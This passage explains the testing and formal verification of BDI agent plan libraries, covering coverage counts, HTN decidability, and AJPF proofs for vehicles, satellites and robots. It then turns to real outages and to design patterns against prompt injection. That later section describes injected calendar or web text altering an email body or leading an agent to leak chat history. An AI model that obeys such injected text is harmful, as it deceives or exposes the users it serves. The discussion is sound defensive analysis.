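Retrying accounts for the whole difference, since without it the BDI tree has 742 runs, far fewer than the conventional maximum. Conventional programs can also recover from errors, through exception handlers, but the 2014 comparison left these out. Winikoff added them in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017) and found that BDI programs still had more paths.

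### Covering every edge instead of every path

Path coverage is a demanding standard, and testers of ordinary software often settle for less. If one draws a program as a diagram with arrows from each step to every step that could follow it, the arrows are called edges. Edge coverage requires some test to follow each arrow at least once, but not every combination of arrows. Winikoff calculated how many tests this would take for the same four trees:

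| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, layers | Actions | Successful runs with retrying | Most paths in a conventional program of the same size | Tests to cover every edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 6.33 × 10^12 | 6.97 × 10^9 | 141 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 1.02 × 10^107 | 5.39 × 10^57 | 6,391 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1.82 × 10^157 | 2.5 × 10^123 | 1,585 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 3.13 × 10^184 | 5.23 × 10^99 | 10,777 |

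A team could write 141 tests by hand and generate 10,777 automatically. Turning off retrying barely reduces these numbers, so under this standard designers don't have to choose between reliability and ease of testing. BDI programs also look less unusual compared with conventional ones. If a realistic 1% of a conventional program's statements are exception handlers, the BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases and fewer in the 776-action case.

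Edge coverage can miss faults that depend on a combination of choices. Suppose the airline adds a second plan for looking up reservations, which uses a backup database when the main one is down, and the backup holds out-of-date card numbers. One test uses the main database and refunds a card. Another uses the backup and issues a voucher. Together they cover both ways of looking up a reservation and both ways of repaying, but neither sends money to a cancelled card, because that happens only when a backup lookup precedes a card refund. Two tests can cover every edge in a sequence of ten two-way choices, but the sequence has 1,024 paths.

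Faults like this are likely in agents because earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), which first proposed the edge analysis, makes this point and suggests that path coverage may be the more appropriate standard for agents. Both standards also leave out values. A test that refunds £100 follows the same path as one that refunds £0, even if only one amount is correct.

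### Recursive libraries as grammars

So far every tree has had a fixed depth. A plan can also post the same goal it is handling, which makes the library recursive. For example, the airline might cancel a group booking like this:

```
PLAN cancel_next
  event:    new goal cancel_group(G)
  context:  the agent believes R is an active reservation in group G
  body:     achieve cancel_booking(R)
            achieve cancel_group(G)

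PLAN group_done
  event:    new goal cancel_group(G)
  context:  no active reservation remains in group G
  body:     send_summary(G)
```

If groups can be any size, there is no longest trace, so these two plans allow infinitely many traces. An interpreter that retries without recording which plans have failed also allows infinitely many. Limiting the length of a trace makes the number finite, but it can still be large. Winikoff and Cranefield examined a tree with one goal and two plans. One plan takes an action and posts the goal again, and the other takes a single action and stops. With at most 62 actions per run, this library has about 3.8 × 10^13 successful runs.

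Nobody can list an infinite set of traces, but a grammar can describe one. A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols until only final symbols remain, and its language is the set of all sequences it can produce. Leaving out failures, the group plans become:

```
group    →  booking group
group    →  send_summary
booking  →  look_up check_flown cancel repay
repay    →  refund_card
repay    →  refund_voucher
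```

Goals correspond to the symbols that the rules replace, plans to the rules, and actions to the final symbols. Researchers have studied this correspondence mostly for hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner uses pre-written methods to break tasks into smaller tasks, much as a BDI agent uses plans to break goals into subgoals. Unlike a BDI agent, an HTN planner looks for a complete sequence of actions before it acts.

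Grammars fall into classes according to how much memory a program needs to recognise their sequences. A regular language needs only a fixed amount. A context-free language may also need a stack, like the one a BDI agent uses for an intention. A context-sensitive language may need memory that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. In *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues worked out which classes HTN methods can generate. Without recursion, the language is finite. If every method puts its steps in a fixed order, the methods generate exactly the context-free languages. Unrestricted methods can also generate some languages that are not context-free, but every language they generate is context-sensitive.

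The extra complexity comes from steps whose order the designer leaves open. One task might place some number of seat holds and then release the same number, while another opens some number of payments and then closes the same number. Each task alone generates a context-free language. If their steps can interleave freely, a program that recognises the combined sequences has to keep two independent counts at once, which it cannot do with a single stack. Höller and colleagues used an abstract version of this example to prove that even methods whose actions have no preconditions or effects can generate languages that are not context-free.

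These classes affect which questions a computer can answer about a library. A trace breaks the airline's rule for one reservation if it contains a cancellation with no successful check before it. A program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise that pattern, and an algorithm can always decide whether a context-free language contains a sequence that matches such a pattern. For methods with fixed step orders, the algorithm could therefore determine whether any of the infinitely many sequences breaks the rule.

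A planner that generates a simpler class of action sequences is not necessarily safer. Some HTN planners may insert actions that no method called for, as long as the resulting plan can run. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) showed in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* that such planners generate only some of the regular languages, because they can stop recursion early and insert whatever is missing. But they could also insert a cancellation where no designer had put one. The sequences are easier to recognise partly because the written methods constrain them less.

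### When no algorithm can tell whether a plan exists

An HTN problem is solvable if its methods can produce a sequence of actions that works from the starting state. In the 1990s, Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that solvability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every HTN problem.

Their proof encodes two context-free grammars as an HTN problem with two tasks that run side by side, one for each grammar. Preconditions and effects make the tasks take turns producing matching symbols, so a plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a sequence in common. No algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. The problem is semi-decidable, which means a search will eventually find a plan if there is one but may run forever if there isn't.

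Suppose a designer wants to know whether a set of methods could ever refund a passenger who is already in the air. The designer could add a last action that requires this outcome, then search for a plan. The search will eventually find one if the methods can cause the outcome, but it may never finish if they can't, so a designer whose methods are safe may never get an answer.

Several restrictions make the question decidable. The table assumes a finite number of facts and no variables.

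| Restriction | Sequences the methods can generate | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some of the context-sensitive languages | Undecidable |
| No recursion | Exactly the finite languages | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Every method has a fixed step order | Exactly the context-free languages | EXPTIME-complete |
| Actions have no preconditions or effects | All context-free and some context-sensitive languages | In NP |
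| The planner may insert actions | Some of the regular languages | Up to NEXPTIME-complete |

Solving an EXPTIME-complete problem takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst case, and a NEXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but finding one may take much longer. Designers can also allow recursion only in the last task of each method, which makes the question decidable even if other steps have no fixed order.

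An auditor checking whether a recorded sequence of actions follows from the methods has an easier task than a designer asking what the agent could ever do. In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues class the auditor's problem as NP-complete at worst.

### Why these results do not carry over directly to BDI agents

Although HTN methods and BDI plans look similar when written down, Winikoff and Cranefield argued that the HTN planning results concern a different question, because a BDI agent's traces include its failed attempts.

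They give the example of a goal with two plans, one with actions a, b and c, and the other with d and e. A planner has two sequences to consider, but a BDI agent might do a, fail at b, and then do d and e. In total, the agent has 7 possible successful runs and 12 failed ones. Most of these 19 runs are not in the language of the grammar, which contains only complete plans.

A property can therefore hold for every sequence in the grammar and still fail when the agent runs. In the airline grammar, every cancellation leads to a refund, because each rule for `repay` ends in one. But the BDI agent can cancel the reservation and then fail at all three refunds.

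The undecidability result doesn't transfer directly either, because it concerns a search for choices that fit together, which a BDI agent does not carry out. In Winikoff and Cranefield's model, whether a plan exists is trivial to decide, since nothing stops a goal from expanding into some sequence of actions. BDI agents can still be impossible to analyse in general, because their plans may contain arbitrary code and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. If a library has only simple actions, finitely many possible values, no recursion and a limit on retries, each goal has a finite set of traces. An algorithm can then decide in principle whether they all obey a rule, even if there are 10^107 of them, too many to list.

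## Proving safety properties of a plan library

A model checker can sometimes prove that a library obeys a rule even when the library has too many traces to list, because many traces pass through the same states. A state is everything that determines what the agent can do next, including its beliefs, goals and half-finished intentions. The checker records each state it reaches and explores onward from it only once. The earlier sequence of ten two-way choices has 1,024 paths, but if both options at each choice lead to the same state, the checker visits only about 30 states.

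Most model checkers examine a simplified description of a program, which someone has to write and which may not match the program. A program model checker runs the program itself instead. The main program model checker for BDI agents is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies AJPF to rescue robots, satellites and cars.

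### How AJPF explores every run

Java PathFinder is a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch. AJPF extends it to BDI languages whose interpreters run in Java, such as Gwendolen, so AJPF checks the plans and the interpreter together. A proof about a Gwendolen agent therefore does not cover the same plans on a platform that selects among them differently.

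An agent's behaviour also depends on what it learns while running. During a check, a small program called the verification environment replaces the outside world. Each time the agent acts, this program randomly chooses which new beliefs and messages the agent receives. An ordinary run would use one random choice, but AJPF branches there and explores every outcome. If the airline agent could learn that the bank has rejected a card and that the airline has grounded a flight, AJPF would explore four cases after each action: neither piece of news, either one alone, or both. Some combinations look absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report that.

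Someone still has to list the possible inputs. For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues took the list from the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs, and worked out the possible messages by reading the other agents' programs. Their proofs therefore don't cover unknown agents or corrupted messages. They also assumed that inputs change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. Most other approaches to verifying BDI agents also cover only some of the environments an agent could meet, according to *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues.

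AJPF's specification language can refer to the agent's own data. B f means that the agent believes f, G f that f is one of its goals, and I f that it has also selected a plan for that goal. A f means that f was the last action to change the environment. The symbol □ stands for "at every point from now on" and ◇ for "at some point". Here is a rule that Dennis and colleagues proved for a cruise-control agent, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead:

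```
□ ( A_car accelerate  →  B_car safe )
```

In words, whenever the agent has just made the car accelerate, it believes that the car is a safe distance behind the one in front. The airline could write a similar rule:

```
□ ( A_agent cancel(R8)  →  B_agent not_flown(R8) )
```

This differs slightly from the airline's original rule, which required only that some earlier check had returned "not flown". Suppose two people ask to cancel R8 and the interpreter alternates between their requests. The agent checks the reservation for the first request and gets "not flown", so the test passes. The traveller then boards, and the agent's check for the second request replaces the stored belief with "flown". The agent then returns to the first request and cancels R8. This satisfies the original rule, even though the agent believes the trip has started. A reviewer could easily miss that order of events,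 but an exhaustive check would find it if the verification environment let the reservation check return a different answer the second time.

### From what happens to what the agent believes

Neither formula refers to where the cars are or whether the customer has really flown. Dennis and colleagues chose to replace the traditional safety property □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, which they describe as the agent never believing that something bad happens. (The formula is slightly stronger than that description, because an agent with no belief either way would violate it.) They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

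The traditional claim is much harder to prove because it concerns the road as well as the program, and an agent's finitely many choices typically have infinitely many possible effects in the world. Engineers can describe the program and the road together as a hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states with equations for how quantities such as speed change within each state. Many checkers for hybrid automata accept only restricted kinds of equation. They often have to analyse the decisions and the physics as one unit, and they scale badly as the decisions become more complex.

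Dennis and colleagues were also worried about hidden assumptions. A model of a road has to assume something about brakes and other drivers, and the people relying on the result may never read the code that contains those assumptions. If the proof covers only the agent's decisions, the assumptions about the world can be stated separately. The researchers also see the agent as a replacement for a human pilot or operator, so they want to know whether it makes the decisions a person would make with the same sensor readings.

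These are good reasons to check decisions separately, but a proof about the decisions alone does not show that the car is safe. If a sensor reports a safe gap where there is none, the car can accelerate into the vehicle ahead without breaking the rule.

### Connecting the agent's beliefs to the world

Designers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about the world. They prove that one component behaves correctly if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, then establish those assumptions by other means.

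Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. That does not yet mean the robot will find anyone. They added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
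- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. By the property AJPF proved, it eventually believes it has been in every square, including the person's. By the second assumption, it really was there, and by the third, so was the person. The first assumption then implies that the robot believed it saw the person, which is a contradiction. So the robot must find the person. An automated theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine squares. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person might walk from an unsearched square into one the robot has already left.

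The same method works for a team, here the searcher and a second robot that lifts the rubble. AJPF proved that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone, and a separate check showed that the lifter frees the person after receiving such a message. If messages always arrive, these results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. Checking the robots separately keeps each search small.

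For the cruise-control agent, the missing part comes from control theory. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physics, to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. Their safe distance is large enough for the following car to stop in time after its reaction delay, even if it brakes at its weakest guaranteed rate while the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. Dennis and colleagues wanted to know whether their agent's goal of reaching the speed limit could make it break the rules. They used AJPF to show that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe.

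The AJPF property covers only part of the rules in the KeYmaera proof, which also require a moving car to brake when the gap is too small. A car that held a steady speed until it hit the one in front would satisfy the AJPF property, because it never accelerated. The agent has a plan that brakes when it stops believing the gap is safe, but the property does not cover braking. AJPF also could not show that the agent brakes within the reaction time, because it cannot check timing.

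### A platoon of vehicles

A larger study ran into problems with both timing and the number of agents. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) deals with convoys in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about five metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells a vehicle in the platoon to open a gap of about 17 metres and then sends an agreement. The joining driver changes lane by hand. The agent then turns on automatic speed control and closes in on the vehicle ahead, turning on automatic steering once the distance is less than 20 metres.

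One rule is that a vehicle must not start the lane change before the leader agrees. For a follower called f3, with some names shortened, the rule is:

```
□ ( G_f3 join_platoon  →  ( ¬D_f3 change_lane  W  B_f3 agreement ) )
```

D means that the agent performs an action, and W means "unless". The formula means that whenever f3 has the goal of joining the platoon, it does not start changing lane unless it first believes that the leader has agreed. The rule covers only the agent's decision, so the driver could still turn the wheel early.

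For brevity, the paper prints several other rules in a weaker form. One states that a vehicle that never believes it is close enough never turns on automatic steering. A vehicle that turned on the steering too early and only later believed it was close enough would satisfy this rule but break the intended requirement. A designer who relies on a proof should read the formula as well as its description.

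Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the program of a single follower, with simple stand-ins for its vehicle and for messages from the others. This took about 12 hours. Checking the whole platoon in AJPF was infeasible, and AJPF could not check timing. They therefore modelled the group separately with timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and checked that model with Uppaal. It included a leader and three followers but left out the agents' internal reasoning. Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify properties such as that a vehicle receives an agreement only after the platoon has opened a gap, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

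The figures of 12 hours and 3 seconds come from very different tasks. AJPF ran the program that controls the vehicle, including all its reasoning about beliefs and goals. Uppaal checked a small model made by hand.

A theorem combines the two sets of results. Here it is for two vehicles, where V is a vehicle, A is its agent program, C is the communication between them, and ∥ means that the parts run side by side:

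```
S = V1 ∥ A1 ∥ C ∥ A2 ∥ V2

if    V1′ ∥ A1 ∥ C′              satisfies the agent rules
and   V2′ ∥ A2 ∥ C′              satisfies the agent rules
and   V1 ∥ A1′ ∥ C ∥ A2′ ∥ V2    satisfies the timing rules
then  S                          satisfies both
```

V′ and C′ are versions of V and C without clocks. They allow everything V and C can do and more, since a message that must arrive within three seconds now only has to arrive eventually. Any rule that holds with V′ and C′ therefore also holds with V and C. Each agent rule concerns only one agent's beliefs, goals and actions, so it stays true when the second vehicle joins the system. A′ is the agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. Kamali and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so A′ has the same timing as A, and the timing rules also hold in the full system.

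This argument works only if no rule mixes belief with time. The theorem doesn't cover a rule such as "Within five seconds, the agent believes the gap is wide enough", although a platoon might well need one. The simplified agents must also match the real programs. Kamali and colleagues built the simplified agents by hand, wrote formulas describing their behaviour, and used AJPF to check that the real program satisfies them.

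They also had to leave two procedures out of the agent. One keeps the platoon safe when messages are late but communication can recover, and the other breaks up the platoon when communication cannot recover. Adding these procedures increased the number of states so much that AJPF failed to verify any property. The proof therefore covers only an agent with no procedure for late messages, which are an obvious danger for vehicles five metres apart.

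### Satellites and the cost of extra inputs

Dennis and colleagues found a similar rise in the resources needed for verification when they studied satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, and each thruster has a spare fuel line that the agent can switch to if the first one breaks. The developers had not written the agent's code with verification in mind. They had already tested it on physical models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures.

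Verification with AJPF still revealed that the agent lacked plans for some cases in which information changed quickly, such as when a thruster broke again after a successful repair, or broke when the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre. The developers added the missing plans. This result alone probably made the verification worthwhile, whatever one thinks of the assumptions behind the final proofs.

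| Failures included in the check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The three checks tested different properties, so the table shows only roughly how the amount of computation grows. The property in the middle row is that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, provided its manoeuvres work and switching fuel lines repairs the thruster. Dennis and colleagues wanted to check this with all three thrusters able to fail, but the formula became too large to process in a reasonable time.

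The longest check covered about 3.5 states per second. AJPF is slow because it runs real code to produce each new state, and some states involve a lot of logical reasoning. A check with few states can therefore take a long time.

### Later tools

One way to speed up verification is to use AJPF only to build a map of the states, then pass the map to another checker. Dennis, Fisher and Webster did this with the established tools SPIN and PRISM in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. PRISM can also calculate probabilities, which AJPF cannot. Another option is to simplify the agent language. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a reduced BDI design that software can translate into a probabilistic model for PRISM. The agent can also run such checks while operating to predict the results of its options before choosing one.

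Simplifying the language can remove behaviour that matters. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) noted in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* that some earlier methods left out features such as recovery from failed plans, which produces most of the traces in Winikoff and Cranefield's counts. They instead used bigraphs, which are diagrams that record which parts of a system contain or connect to others, together with rules for changing the diagrams.

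*Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) extends this method to agents with uncertain beliefs. Each belief has a score for it and a score against it, and the agent holds the belief only if the score for it is higher. In the paper's example, a robotic submarine has to find a pipeline, survey it and send a report, and can do each job at one of three depths. The belief that it has found the pipeline starts with a score of 3 against. A scan from far above the seabed adds at most 3 in favour, which is at best a tie, so no survey plan becomes applicable and the mission fails. A scan close to the seabed adds 5 in favour with probability 0.9.

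PRISM calculated that the chance of completing the mission ranges from 0 to 0.81, depending on which plans the agent selects. The agent has the highest chance if it scans close to the seabed and then surveys from higher up, where seaweed is less likely to jam a thruster. Each of these two steps succeeds with probability 0.9, giving 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. However, the agent counts the mission as complete once it has tried to send the report. If completion also requires the agent to believe that the report was sent, the highest chance falls to 0.73.

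These probabilities are exact for the model, but they depend on numbers the designers supplied. They also aren't a guarantee in the sense used so far, since even the best strategy fails about a fifth of the time. They could still help an operator decide whether to send the submarine.

The method still scales poorly. As Archibald and colleagues increased the number of patches of land a drone had to survey, the time needed to build the model grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. Checking a property on the finished model took less than 0.01 seconds. They also excluded recursive plans, such as the airline's plan for cancelling a group booking.

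Some recent work keeps AJPF but gives it a much smaller agent. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built an inspection robot for nuclear sites with ordinary, unverified navigation software and a separate safety agent that has a single plan. If the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, the agent tells it to stop. AJPF checked this rule:

```
□ ( B_agent too_close  →  ◇ B_agent stopped )
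```

This result is weaker than the requirement, which was to stop immediately. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the formula requires only that the agent eventually believes the robot has stopped. The plan also adds the belief `stopped` itself, right after sending the command, so the agent would believe the robot had stopped even if its wheels were still turning. The verification environment printed in the paper supplies `stopped` at random and never supplies `too_close`. If no other code supplies `too_close`, the rule holds trivially, because the agent never believes it is too close.

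To support the proof, Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to show that a model of the connecting software replaces every movement command with zero speed after a stop request. They also moved obstacles into the robot's path in the laboratory, and it stopped every time. These tests are better evidence that the wheels stop, although they cover only the situations the team tried.

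*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents, partly because AJPF can check the code that will run. The check happens before the agent runs, so it does not slow the agent down.

Other tools from 2026 run much faster on simpler inputs. *TraceFix* (2026) describes a system that checks the rules by which several agents coordinate. Every check finished in under a minute, including the one on the largest model, which had 7.7 million states. The rate for that model was at least 128,000 states per second, tens of thousands of times the rate in the longest satellite check. The comparison is rough because the computers were different and the tool examined models of message-passing instead of running the agents' code.

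*Agentproof* (2026) reports checking the structure of a 5,000-step workflow graph in about 105 milliseconds, though the real workflows in its collection had only 5 to 12 steps. The tool treats every branch as possible, whatever its condition. It could therefore confirm that the airline's check comes before the cancellation, but probably not that the check returned "not flown", because that depends on a condition being true.

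### Why a readable, finite library may still be too costly to check

Readable plans helped with these proofs. The cruise-control rule could refer to a belief named `safe` because the program stores one, whereas proofs about neural networks need different methods. The satellite developers could list the possible inputs by reading the code, and fix the agent by adding a plan when a check failed.

Readability can also make the search smaller. In property-based slicing, a tool removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the rule being checked. Neither of the airline's repayment plans can cancel a booking or change a belief about whether the customer has flown, so a checker might be able to ignore most of what they do when testing the cancellation rule. A human reviewer makes the same simplification when reading the library. Dennis and colleagues listed slicing among the improvements they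 were investigating for AJPF.

The number of states can still be unmanageable. If an agent has ten yes-or-no inputs that can change independently, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to consider after each action, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million. A short library that responds to many sensors may therefore be harder to check than a long one that responds to few.

Developers generally have to rerun the proofs after adding a plan to the library. A 12-hour check is tolerable for a vehicle whose software changes twice a year, but not for an airline that edits its procedures every day. Where proof is impractical, developers can use simulation, which handles larger systems but, like other testing, gives no guarantee. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) demonstrates the method with 17 simulated drones and suggests that it could extend to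 thousands.

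## How approved procedures can still cause harm

An agent can pass every test and proof and still do damage with approved plans. It may act on a false belief, choose a plan that doesn't fit the request, or put the wrong value into the right plan. Two plans that are harmless on their own may interfere with each other. The library, or the interpreter that runs it, may contain a mistake that every reviewer missed.

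### Acting on a false belief

Context conditions and the AJPF proofs both concern the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a false belief can perfectly follow an approved plan when nobody would want it to.

Something similar happened on 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other companies. Its load balancers spread incoming traffic across many servers, and a separate program regularly checks the health of each node. This automation is not a BDI agent, but it too runs procedures that people wrote in advance. As a library plan, the relevant one would look like this:

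```
PLAN remove_node
  event:    a health check of node N has finished
  context:  the check failed
  body:     take N out of service
```

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an earlier fault had delayed the network settings of newly started servers. The checking program put these servers into service before their settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the nodes were healthy. The automation repeatedly removed those nodes and put them back when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered a larger approved procedure, which took capacity out of service across whole groups of data centres. Some customers' applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. Engineers ended the problem by turning off the larger procedure.

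In response, AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger the larger procedure. The limit applies whether or not the checks are right, which is useful because the automation has no way to detect errors in them. The drawback is presumably that when many nodes really are broken, some will stay in service for longer.

A learned planner that relied on the same checks could make the same mistake. It might identify failing and recovering every few minutes as abnormal for a healthy node, but nobody could count on that.

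### Choosing the wrong plan

A BDI interpreter matches structured goals against event patterns, but customers write in ordinary language, so another program has to decide which goal a message expresses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to build agents in which a language model does this kind of work safely. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an agent reads a text, such as an email or a web page, and wrongly treats part of it as an instruction.

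The action-selector pattern is the simplest of the six. The language model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never receives what those actions return, so malicious text in the returned data cannot influence it. For example, a customer-service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the pages for changing a password or payment details. A malicious request can still mislead the model, but only into choosing another action on the list.

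This is close to a plan library with a language model in charge of plan selection, and the bound on actions holds however badly the model performs. The model can still pick the wrong action, though. In one version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, for a furniture shop, developers write a list of acceptable requests and the system looks for the closest match to the customer's message. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is

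u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the best match scores above some threshold, the system carries out the matching request.

Suppose the airline used this method, and a customer wrote "What happens if I cancel R8?" The closest entry might be "Cancel my reservation". The agent would then run `cancel_unflown`, find that R8 exists and that the customer has not flown, and cancel it. The cancellation would satisfy every context condition, every test and the airline's rule, none of which covers whether the customer wanted to cancel. A higher threshold would prevent some of these errors, but the agent would turn away more customers who phrased a reasonable request in an unusual way.

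Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate embeddings, but say that every request on the list is presumably safe to carry out. This is true of showing someone a link but much less true of cancelling an order, which their furniture agent can also do, because a cancellation is safe only if the customer asked for it.

Designers can narrow the action here too, by having the agent open the cancellation page for R8 and leave the last click to the customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest making customers log in before the agent acts on an order, so that a wrong choice cannot affect another customer's order. A learned planner can misread a request in the same way, and its mistakes are harder to limit because it isn't choosing from a short list.

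### Putting a harmful value into a correct plan

On 28 February 2017, a member of the team that runs S3, Amazon's storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), this person was authorised and was following an established playbook, which called for removing a few servers. One input to the command was wrong, so it removed many more, including servers that tracked where all the stored data was. S3 took more than four hours to recover fully.

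The playbook was sound and the operator chose the right step, but the step required the operator to fill in a value, like the R in `cancel(R)`. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The new check rules out only the most damaging values, so it doesn't require information about which servers the operator meant to remove.

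An attacker can also supply the harmful value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show this with their plan-then-execute pattern, in which a language model writes a fixed list of steps before it reads any outside data. They imagine an assistant that receives the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". It writes a plan with two steps:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
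```

The blank is the body of the email, which the assistant fills in after reading the calendar. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in that calendar, and this injected text can change the body of the email. The boss might then receive a message, apparently from a trusted employee, asking for approval of a payment. The injected text cannot add a third step, such as deleting the user's files, or change the address, which came from the user's request.

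The pattern protects control flow (the choice and order of steps) but not data flow (the movement of values between steps). A library plan also leaves data flow unprotected, because reviewers cannot check values that customers supply after the review, such as reservation numbers.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares agents that commit to a plan before acting with ReAct, a common design in which a language model chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. In a ReAct agent, text on a web page can lead to an entirely new action, such as sending the user's chat history to a stranger. A learned planner that commits to its plan first is as well protected against new actions as an agent with a plan library, but neither is protected against harmful values in the planned actions.

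The protection fixed steps give also depends on how specific they are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Some values can determine a step's target as well as its content. If the user asks the calendar assistant to notify "my regular collaborators", it has to work out the recipients from old emails and meetings, so an attacker may be able to influence the addresses.

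One defence is to give each blank a type, which restricts the values it can hold. For example, an assistant forwarding this month's invoices can give each file to a separate model that may answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice". The model may misclassify a malicious file, causing the assistant to forward it, but the model's answer can't carry an instruction from the file. Similarly, the airline could let `refund` accept only a card already on file, so nobody could enter a new card number.

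Types restrict the form of a value but can't ensure that it is the right one. R8 and R9 are both valid reservation numbers, so the airline also needs to check that the reservation belongs to the customer. Types are also little help with the body of an email, which has to be free text. The assistant could ask the user to approve each message, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader may miss data hidden in invisible characters. A system called CaMeL instead tracks where each value came from and restricts where it may go.

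### Running two safe plans at once

The AWS outage of October 2025 had begun the night before, when two copies of a program interfered with each other. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, has an entry in the internet's address directory that tells other computers where to find it. One program regularly produced a new list of addresses for this entry, and three copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the lists into effect. Each Enactor followed two sensible procedures:

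- Before applying a list, check that it is newer than the one last applied.
- After applying a list, delete any lists that are much older.

That night, one Enactor (A below) made its check and then ran into unusually long delays. Another (B) picked up a much newer list and quickly finished applying it:

```
A:  check that its list is newer: yes
B:  apply a much newer list everywhere
B:  start deleting old lists
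A:  apply its own list, which is now old, over B's
B:  delete A's list, because it is so old
```

The last step removed every address from DynamoDB's entry. It also left the system in a state no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand. New connections to the database failed for more than two and a half hours. The after-effects included the delayed network settings that caused the false health checks.

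A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it. The double refund in the airline example had the same cause, since both requests looked up R8 before either had cancelled it. Reviewers who read the two Enactor procedures separately would probably approve both.

Designers can add a lock that stops other Enactors from changing the entry from the moment Enactor A makes its check until it has finished. AWS ran three independent Enactors so that the others could continue if one had trouble, but an Enactor that stalled while holding the lock would stop them all. If the lock expired after a minute, the others could continue, but the stalled one might later resume and apply its old list. It would be safer to check again at each change and to refuse to delete a list that is in use. AWS turned this automation off worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections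 against incorrect lists before turning it back on.

Learned planners are just as prone to this problem. Two of them working for the same airline could each write a reasonable plan for R8 and still refund it twice. Checking each plan before it runs would not necessarily help, because neither plan is faulty on its own.

### Errors in the library or the interpreter

NASA ran into a timing error of this kind in May 1999, when it let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a space probe built to try out new technology. The Remote Agent had an onboard planner that built plans during the flight and an Executive that carried them out using task programs people had written in advance, so it was only partly a library agent.

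The main experiment began on 17 May. By the next morning, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the Remote Agent had failed to turn off the probe's engine as expected. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, but the Executive was stuck in a deadlock, with two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One of them ran a loop that came down to this:

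```
repeat:
    if no new signal has arrived since last time:
        wait for a signal
    note how many signals have arrived
    signal the other task
```

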